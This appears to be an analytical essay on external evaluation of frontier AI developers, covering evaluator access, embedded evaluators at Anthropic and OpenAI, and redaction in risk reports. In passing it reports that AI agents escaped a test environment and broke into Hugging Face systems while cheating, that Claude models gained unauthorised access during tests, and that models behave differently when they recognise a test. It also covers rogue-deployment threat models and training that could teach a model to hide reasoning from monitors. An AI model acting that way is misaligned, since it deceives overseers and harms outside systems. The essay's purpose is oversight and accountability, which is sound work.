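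A model can also cause harm while its developer is using it internally. If it sabotages the developer's work or escapes from a test months before public launch, an evaluation just before launch comes too late. AISI has suggested testing at several points, such as when a model in training outperforms the best existing models, or after release, when the developer connects it to a new tool.

### Models that recognise a test

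Evaluators have long worried that a model might behave well only because it can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) calls this ability "evaluation awareness" and argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with it.

Some of the best evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often each model took "covert actions", in which it deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

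The trained models had also become more likely to remark in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from the chain of thought and decreased when they added them, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. So some of the improvement may have occurred because the models thought they were being tested, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

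Evaluation awareness seems to be growing. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rate of 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Some models searched their test environment for the file that would be used to grade them.

Suppose that half of dangerous models recognise the test that otherwise catches nine in ten of them, and behave perfectly while taking it. The test now catches 45% of dangerous models, and the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous rises from 1.1% to 5.8%. An evaluator who didn't know that models recognised the test would still report 1.1%. Raw chains of thought help only when the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Otherwise evaluators have to look for that suspicion in the model's internals, or study how the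 model behaves in real use, and both require more than the ability to ask it questions.

### METR's report on four companies

In early 2026 METR tried a broader kind of evaluation. It wanted to know whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) working inside frontier companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part between 16 February and 16 March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment of each company and its internal use of AI. METR wants to repeat this assessment periodically, regardless of model launches.

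Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. Each also gave METR non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing. METR considered this more direct access to such information than outside evaluators had previously had. METR also drew on a separate exercise, begun by an Anthropic employee, in which testers working inside the company looked for ways around its defences.

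METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it very hard to shut down. Testing four finished models could hardly have supported this conclusion, because opportunity depends on what each company allows its agents to do and how closely it watches them.

An important weakness of the terms was that a company could withdraw without anyone announcing it, until it had approved the use of its non-public information in the report. A company that disliked where the work was heading could have left, and the report would have covered only the remaining participants. There is no sign that any company did this, but the published report would look the same if one had. METR acknowledges that it offered this option partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies, and that it did not design the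 pilot to provide robust accountability.

METR also depended on the companies for most of the internal facts. An outsider can check whether the documents a company provides are consistent with one another and with the model's behaviour, but noticing that a document is missing is much harder.

Access did not improve steadily from there. In June METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an ordinary confidentiality agreement. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails, raw chains of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR's staff used the model through a remote connection and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

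### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Any evaluation of a finished model would have come too late to catch this, because the break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing.

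OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. They initially had two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to the magazine Mother Jones.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute per item, one person would need 146 eight-hour days to read 70,000 of them. The three investigators spent a combined 18 person-days on site, which only roughly indicates how long they worked. To cope with the volume, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong,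 overconfident or missing key details.

OpenAI let outsiders examine an embarrassing failure within weeks, when it could have published only its own account. The investigators could establish with some confidence that certain things had happened by checking individual messages. But the time limit left them much less able to rule out other important events, because that would have required someone reliable to read nearly everything.

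### The September pledges and Anthropic's terms for METR

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down how fast models improve. His first step was to bring in embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a developer for a period with access to its internal systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by pledging that OpenAI would do the same, with what Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* called "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House accord. Nobody had settled what counted as employee-like, so what the pledges meant in practice depended on the agreements that followed.

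Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. METR can examine risks, incidents and the company's practices.

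Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models (the design of the network) remain off limits to evaluators. The first two have little to do with most safety questions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Evaluators may seldom need these details, but they would matter a great deal if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, because evaluators rely heavily on the chain of thought.

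Anthropic also separates the six from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it hard for the team to ask colleagues for a second opinion.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where regulators place examiners inside the institution, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that big banks get whole teams of resident examiners who rotate, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell's company works in AI security and he has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but he is right that the evaluators have access to far more material than six people can read. The Hugging Face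 investigators also had more material than they could read, though on a smaller scale. The six can still choose what to read, so they can follow up a lead that nobody at Anthropic thought to mention.

### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

OpenAI took a different approach on 16 November, when it announced agreements with four organisations and gave each a particular task.

Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about "subversion", which means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can examine the relevant code and data, look at training runs together with the rewards the model received, and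 query checkpoints. This access covers the stages that a pre-launch test tends to miss.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour that METR had proposed. The two have agreed in principle on another assessment but not on its scope.

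Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour are good enough. The two organisations hope to follow this in early 2027 with about eight weeks of work, partly on how test results affect decisions to release a model. Goodfire's researchers will study what happens inside models during training. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes the work closer to technical help than to an outside check. The newsletter writer Zvi makes a similar point in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

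| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Apollo: six |
| Duration | Reuters gives no end date | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Apollo: four claims about subversion. METR: one large training run. Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire: the internals of models in training |
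| Excluded material | Customer data, legally privileged information and, by default, model architecture | Apollo: anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods, plus whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo: employees whom OpenAI authorises, though Apollo can suggest names. Transluce: researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance |
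| Internal messaging | Reuters mentions internal systems in general, but not messaging | No access to Slack, the company's messaging tool |

The arrangements differ most in what evaluators can see by default. METR's staff at Anthropic can see whatever their counterparts in the risk teams can, unless it falls into an excluded category, while Apollo's staff at OpenAI can see only what the agreement covers. This may matter little if both evaluators know in advance exactly what they need, but it matters a lot when nobody outside the company has thought to ask about an important fact.

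Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo simply because it is unfavourable. The promise is valuable, but Apollo may find it hard to verify, since it would have to judge OpenAI's reason for withholding a document without seeing the document.

### Does OpenAI's access count as "employee-like"?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also pointed out that an actual employee would expect to use Slack and speak to colleagues without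 permission.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident and one of three safety researchers the company later dismissed. He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". Zvi welcomes all four collaborations but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones objects that a company under investigation should not have the final say over so much of what investigators examine. Its article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

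OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get formal statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those most important for assessing safety claims.

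The critics are clearly right about the wording of the pledge. Someone who needs approval to talk to most colleagues and cannot read the company's messages does not have the access an employee has. The lack of standards, which OpenAI cites, explains why it started small, but there were no standards when Altman made the promise either.

Whether the terms are good enough depends on the claim an evaluator wants to make. METR could plausibly support a conclusion such as "we searched OpenAI's largest training run and found these kinds of misbehaviour". It helps that OpenAI chose its largest run, since METR would have learned less about the company's most advanced work from a small one. Apollo may be able to say more about how a specific model learned to deceive than an evaluator with general access and no particular focus. But neither could conclude that OpenAI had no other serious problems. Checkpoints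 and a list of approved interviewees would be little help in finding out whether staff had raised concerns about a launch or managers had cut a test short.

Approved lists also create a bias, even if no one intends it. Managers will naturally nominate people who know the subject well and explain it clearly. These are often the people who designed the safeguards, and they may share the assumptions an evaluator is there to question. Employees who doubt the safeguards can still reach Apollo, but only if they are willing to let OpenAI know they want to talk.

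### The security case for limiting access

Frontier companies have serious reasons to be careful about evaluator access. A competitor or hostile government that stole a model's weights could use years of expensive research and remove the model's safeguards. Knowledge of the safety filters could help people get past them.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) give the most detailed account of these dangers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. Their Access–Risk Matrix lists kinds of evaluator access and rates how much each would contribute to harms such as theft of the model, tampering and accidental exposure. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism for the harm,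 which would be significantly harder to bring about without it. "Medium" means the access meaningfully helps, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited.

Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access in the matrix. It rates high for tampering, bypassing safeguards, repurposing the model for harm and continued use after access should have ended. Read-only access to internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure, and access to training data rates high for helping someone reconstruct the model's capabilities. Querying the model and seeing its test results carry the lowest overall risk, but querying still rates high for bypassing safeguards, and a patient attacker can train an imitation of the model on its answers.

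The access that would most improve an evaluation often worries security staff the most. For example, fine-tuning helps evaluators uncover suppressed abilities, but it also changes the model.

The matrix is better evidence about what could go wrong than about how often it does. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their examples did not involve evaluators. In one of the closest, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. That case supports a rule against handing out copies. It is much weaker evidence about the risk from an evaluator using a company laptop in a company office, where the weights never leave the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and recommend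 controls such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of what evaluators do, and access limited to what the task requires.

The matrix doesn't cover access to staff interviews or internal messages, so it doesn't directly support OpenAI's restrictions on either. There is still a sensible argument for caution about messages, because a company's Slack mixes safety discussions with customer information, legal advice and unreleased research, and showing someone only the relevant parts would take a lot of work. That seems to me a good reason to exclude certain channels, but a weaker reason to exclude all of them. It has little bearing on whether an evaluator should be allowed to speak privately with an engineer.

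Security controls cannot fully protect trade secrets, because a company can't make an evaluator forget a training method. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several developers could pass on such knowledge without meaning to. The concern is realistic, since METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet evaluators may need the same information. Someone familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this had led to disputes.

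Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If a developer sees the questions in a test, it could train the model to answer them, even by accident, and the test would become useless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that any lasting solution has to protect both parties.

One possibility is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) compares the method to the "millionaires' problem", in which two people want to find out who is richer without revealing how much they have. The developer and evaluator first agree on published code. The enclave then runs that code on the developer's model and the evaluator's questions and gives both of them the result, without showing the developer the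 questions or the evaluator the weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has taken part in one such evaluation, using a private set of questions.

The technology is not ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues point out that everyone involved has to be online at the same time and that the tools need to handle large computations more efficiently. If the technology matures, companies will find it harder to cite security when refusing white-box tests. But evaluators can use an enclave only for questions that someone has written as code, which excludes most of what they would want to ask an employee.

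## What redaction removes from a risk report

However much an evaluator sees inside a company, the public learns only what the evaluator publishes, and the company usually has some say in that. Companies also edit their own risk reports before releasing them. Blacked-out passages attract most of the suspicion, but a risk report can leave its readers uninformed in four ways:

- Marked redaction: the company removes a passage and shows that it has done so. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]".
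- Unmarked redaction: the company removes a passage and closes up the text, so the page looks complete.
- Omission: the company knows something relevant but never puts it in the report.
- Evidence never gathered: nobody ran the test or searched the records, so the company doesn't know the answer either.

A reviewer with the unredacted text has a big advantage over the public in dealing with redactions, but a much smaller one with omissions and missing evidence.

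| | Public reader | Reviewer with the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Marked redaction | Knows that something is missing, and perhaps why | Can read it |
| Unmarked redaction | Cannot tell | Can find it by comparing the two versions |
| Omission | Notices only if another source mentions the fact | Notices only by asking questions or seeing other records |
| Evidence never gathered | Can notice if expert enough to know which test is missing | Can also ask the company whether the work exists |

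Outsiders may notice missing evidence more easily than a risk the report omits, because a specialist who reads how a company tested its model can see that an obvious experiment is absent. But they can only notice gaps they would think to look for. Anthropic's contractors had unfiltered access to its models for months before the February report, which, as the company later admitted, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An unredacted copy would not have revealed the problem, because the people who wrote it didn't know about it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

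Another case involves Claude Opus 4.6, a model that METR had already reviewed. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). The search missed some relevant transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

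In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The January incident happened during a test, so METR's statement about public use still holds. But the incident was clearly relevant to a report about harmful actions that a model takes on its own, and METR could not have found it by reading the unredacted text. METR learned of it partly because it had asked for something else.

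Omissions are harder to rule out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) had a moderately better opinion of Anthropic after reading the 186-page August report, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Public readers have no good way to check this.

Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5, one of its own models, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft August report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. After 24 minutes the model produced a review that called the section candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. One was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the other two would have been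 worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it left the incident out.

The model had a conflict of interest, which is stated in its review, so the review shouldn't count as an independent check. But the model had enough access to look for omissions, which most human reviewers of these reports have lacked.

### METR's test for redactions

METR has assessed the redactions in two of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, the 2025 pilot and the 2026 report on Opus 4.6. It used the same four criteria both times:

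1. Scope: how much did the company remove, and what kind of material was it?
2. Justification: does METR agree with the reasons the company gave publicly?
3. Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. Materiality: do the redactions bear on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would have directly increased the risk of misuse or revealed commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". METR could read all of the redacted text, and so could Anthropic's internal stress-testing team and its technical employees more broadly.

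METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filtered training data, trained its models and changed them between generations, along with the status of some internal research. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred. METR agreed that they all fell under the two stated grounds, and thought that publishing the material would have done little for transparency or safety and might even have done some harm.

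Two of the redactions were material, however. One concealed details of how Claude Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. The other concealed an estimate of how much "effective compute" had grown between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Effective compute is the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improving its algorithms. If a company triples its computation and its algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold.

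Part of Anthropic's argument was that Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex tasks to carry out serious sabotage. An estimate of the growth in effective compute helped METR decide whether to believe this, because modest growth would make a sudden, unnoticed jump in ability less likely. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing information. In the final report, Anthropic said it had shared an estimate with METR but did not disclose the estimate itself. METR considered this level of disclosure appropriate.

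A redaction can be both material and appropriate. It is material if the removed information matters to the conclusion, but deciding whether it is appropriate also means weighing the harm that publishing the information would do. The effective-compute figure could help a competitor work out how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving, and a reader checking the safety argument would need the same figure. Bucknall and colleagues use the term "privacy problem" for situations in which one party needs information that another wants to keep private.

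METR's fourth criterion is too narrow. Taken literally, it covers only redactions that bear on METR's disagreements with the company. But a redacted passage that persuades METR to agree matters just as much to a reader deciding whether to agree. The effective-compute estimate was such a passage, and METR reported it anyway.

METR also said it could not directly verify the estimate, so it had to trust Anthropic that the number was right. The public had to trust METR's judgment that the number supported the argument.

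The 2026 report on Opus 4.6 contained five redactions, each with a footnote giving a reason. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR thought that the first label fitted most of the four passages, but that one was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR would have labelled the fifth redaction "public safety and operational security reasons".

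These are small corrections, but labels are often the only information readers have about a redacted passage. "Operational security" suggests that the passage describes the company's defences, which "public safety" alone does not.

On balance, METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. None of the redacted material had much influence on METR's conclusions.

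### What METR learned in private

METR's criteria apply only to text that Anthropic wrote into the report and then redacted. During the 2026 review, METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed METR's assessment.

For example, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. METR objected that Anthropic should investigate why. Anthropic then told METR something about the cause, and METR withdrew the objection, but readers still don't know what the cause was.

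METR likewise reduced the severity of a concern that Anthropic's training might have rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training environments for such incentives and gave METR further information about the scan. METR did publish one awkward detail from that exchange, that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Anthropic had done a basic human review of those.

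In its private answers, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can secretly complete a harmful side task, had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

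METR stated that it did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave each of these pieces of information out of the report. It applied four criteria to five redacted passages but none to omitted material that had affected its conclusions more. Reviewing the omissions would have been a large task, since nobody can list everything a report might have included. But without that review, METR's approval of a report's redactions does not mean that it considers the report complete.

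METR's questions exposed a more serious problem in the 2025 review. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down suspicious reasoning. A model penalised for this might learn to keep such reasoning out of its chain of thought, where monitors would look for it. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

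METR published its list of assumptions but could not publish Anthropic's answers. To check for misrepresentation, it also got permission to interview employees who had not seen those answers. By publication it had interviewed one, and found no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's account and the company's.

Redaction can affect the review as well as the report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that the older model's good behaviour was reassuring. METR disagreed because of what Anthropic had told it privately about changes in scale and training. During Anthropic's prepublication check, METR reworded this objection to reveal less about those changes. Readers therefore know that METR disagrees with Anthropic, but they can't judge which of them is right.

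### Checking one claim

The Opus 4.6 report also had to address whether the model could do the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic's determination that it could not rested mainly on an internal survey. According to the report, 0 of 16 participants believed that better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. This claim breaks down into several parts, some of which the public can check:

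- The original answers. A reader can check these against Anthropic's system card for the model, where three participants said such a replacement was likely and two said it was already possible. That makes five out of 16, or 31%.
- The change to zero. The system card also discloses that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. A reader has to take the company's word for the new answers.
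- The reason for the change. The follow-up may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or the five may have felt pressure to give a different answer. METR raised the second possibility and said it was very uncertain how much it mattered, because it had no detailed description of the process.
- The strength of the result. A reader can work this out. If a share q of all staff held the belief, the chance that a random sample of 16 would include none of them is (1 − q)¹⁶. This is still 5% when q is 17%. So even if the 16 were a random sample and gave their honest views, as many as about one in six staff could plausibly have disagreed.
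- The model's actual ability. The survey measured opinions about this. METR thought that tests capable of putting an upper limit on the model's abilities were still feasible, and recommended that Anthropic create them.

METR had the unredacted report and still could not explain why five people changed their minds, because the report left out the information it needed. METR also wanted evidence from better capability tests, which nobody had gathered. Publishing the full report would not fix either problem.

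METR found a related mistake in the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In summarising a staff survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR (2026) said that, on that report's evidence alone, it would probably disagree that the risk was very low. It agreed only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations. Readers who hear just that METR agreed with Anthropic might wrongly conclude that METR found the published argument convincing.

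### Who controls what an evaluator publishes

Publication terms range from full editorial freedom to company control. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, surveyed AI companies about which of several arrangements they had used. The options ranged from letting evaluators publish without approval once the model was released to having the company review the report and publish it itself. Several arrangements from 2026 fall between these two.

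| Arrangement | What the company can do | What readers can learn about removals |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, March | Redact sensitive information or veto the review | METR can say that redactions took place |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report on four companies, published after a February–March assessment | Withhold its own non-public evidence, but not block the report | METR notes a removal if it considers it highly relevant |
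| OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research, July–August | Redact sensitive information from a broad public summary | The evaluators cannot disclose redactions independently |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR, October | Require narrowly defined redactions, with no veto | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing its content |
| OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, November | Request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

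Anthropic's veto over METR's review in March was weaker than it sounds, because METR could tell people throughout that it was reviewing the report, and they would have wondered why if no review had appeared. METR said it wanted future company checks to cover only redactions, and its October agreement with Anthropic set that limit.

METR did not let companies approve the Frontier Risk Report as a whole, but each could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR opened the report with a general assurance that, apart from the removals it had noted, nothing missing was important to its conclusions. It admits that judging importance was subjective, and that it did not note the removal by companies of a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, so the public saw a somewhat weaker case than the one METR had.

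METR also acknowledges that it wanted to keep good relationships with the companies, and that this affected which redactions it disputed. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Most careful writers would drop such claims anyway, but readers can't tell how often METR would have done the same for a company it never expected to work with again.

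Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used a similar general assurance in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their report on the Hugging Face break-in. Such an assurance gives the evaluator's opinion of the redactions but doesn't show where they were, so a reader with different expertise cannot work out from the surrounding text what might be missing.

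The terms of OpenAI's summer pilot were weaker still. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal systems between 21 July and 11 August. CNA reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier work, the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. They expected more transparency in future.

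A company has good reason to keep some of the full report private for a time, since a detailed account of weak points in its defences could help an attacker. But OpenAI had no obvious security reason to prevent the evaluators from saying that it had removed something. Evaluators can describe redactions without revealing much. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato listed the redacted material in an online comment: details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of it had affected METR's conclusions.

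The October agreement lets Anthropic redact much the same material that is off limits to METR's evaluators, such as customer data, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Naming the categories in advance makes it harder for a company to invent a reason to redact an embarrassing finding. METR's right to question redactions publicly, which Reuters also reported, gives Anthropic a further reason not to stretch the categories. Even so, the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment show that narrow rules do not guarantee that readers will see the most important material.

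Under its agreement with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and report what it found. Without access to those logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and honest mistakes, since a single employee may well be wrong about how a large system works. It also gives the company control over unwritten information, which is what evaluators most need employees for.

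Apollo's right to report a refusal makes the rule considerably less restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot. The right's usefulness depends on how specific Apollo can be. Readers would learn something useful from "OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about monitoring coverage" but almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation."

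Transluce accepted a different limit. It cannot share any results about OpenAI's internal-only models with the public, even if a result is harmless. These models may be more capable than anything the company has released.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 is the clearest of the three main sets of rules on redaction. A frontier developer may redact the documents the law requires it to publish when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the nature of any redaction and the reason for it in the published version, as far as that reason allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

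These rules effectively prohibit most unmarked redactions in the documents they cover, and they make METR's quibble about labels more important. Under California law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Plenty of commercially sensitive information meets this definition, but a fact doesn't become a trade secret merely because it would embarrass the company or hurt sales. A developer that labels a redaction "intellectual property" when the passage contains none may need a better justification where the law applies.

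SB 53 does less about omissions. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and a developer that writes a short summary may have nothing to redact. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could cover an omission that made a published statement misleading, but probably not a company's failure to mention a subject at all.

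The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 let developers make "appropriate redactions" to their published safety protocols, for example to protect public safety, trade secrets or the privacy of employees and customers. It also required them to show state officials, on request, a version with only the redactions that federal law required. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act closer to California's law, so the 2025 text is a better guide to what legislators wanted than to what developers will have to do.

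Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office sees more than the public does. Signatories must give it unredacted frameworks and model reports, apart from any redactions that national security law requires in the model reports. They can leave sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards out of the public summaries. The public may see less under this system than under a rule requiring the full document with redactions marked, because a summary doesn't show what was left out. But the AI Office, a public authority that doesn't rely on the company to invite it back, can read the original.

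### Can a trusted reader make up for redaction?

Companies have good reasons to redact risk reports. A precise account of which steps a model can help with in making a pathogen would be useful to someone trying to make one. A description of how a company monitors its models could help a thief or a malicious employee avoid detection. A misaligned model might also learn about the defences against it if the report ended up in its training data. METR's reviews end with a "canary", a unique string of characters that helps developers filter the document out of training data, but this works only if developers filter for it.

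Trade secrets are a more contentious reason for redaction, because the company benefits directly from keeping them. But a less careful competitor could use a full account of Anthropic's training methods to progress faster, which could make the world more dangerous.

Banning redaction would also backfire, because companies would leave sensitive passages out of their reports instead of marking them as redacted. METR could then no longer read those passages, and the public would no longer know that anything had been withheld. Critics who judge reports by the number of redactions may therefore punish the companies that write the most candid drafts.

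The usual response to the remaining worry is to let someone outside the company read everything and tell the public whether the redactions matter. Judging by METR's two reviews, this works fairly well for the redacted passages themselves. METR identified the two material redactions in 2025, got Anthropic to tell readers more about them, and criticised details of the 2026 labels. The reviews should reduce any suspicion that Anthropic was using these redactions to hide alarming findings.

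Letting a trusted reader see the redacted material doesn't solve every problem. METR could see the effective-compute estimate but not verify it. It is also one organisation with particular expertise, and a biologist or a security engineer might think a passage matters when METR thought it trivial. When METR disagrees with Anthropic on the basis of redacted facts, neither can fully explain its position to the public, which has to choose whom to trust. People who doubt METR's independence for other reasons will not be convinced by its assurances about redactions either.

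Some of these problems would shrink if companies replaced sensitive passages with less precise versions instead of deleting them. Anthropic could have published an upper limit on the growth in effective compute, such as "less than tenfold", if that was true and enough to support the argument. METR's 2025 request for a summary and Claude's 2026 suggestion to describe an incident in abstract terms were both proposals of this kind. If a company says that even a rough version would be too dangerous or costly to publish, it is making a much stronger claim, which a reviewer can test.

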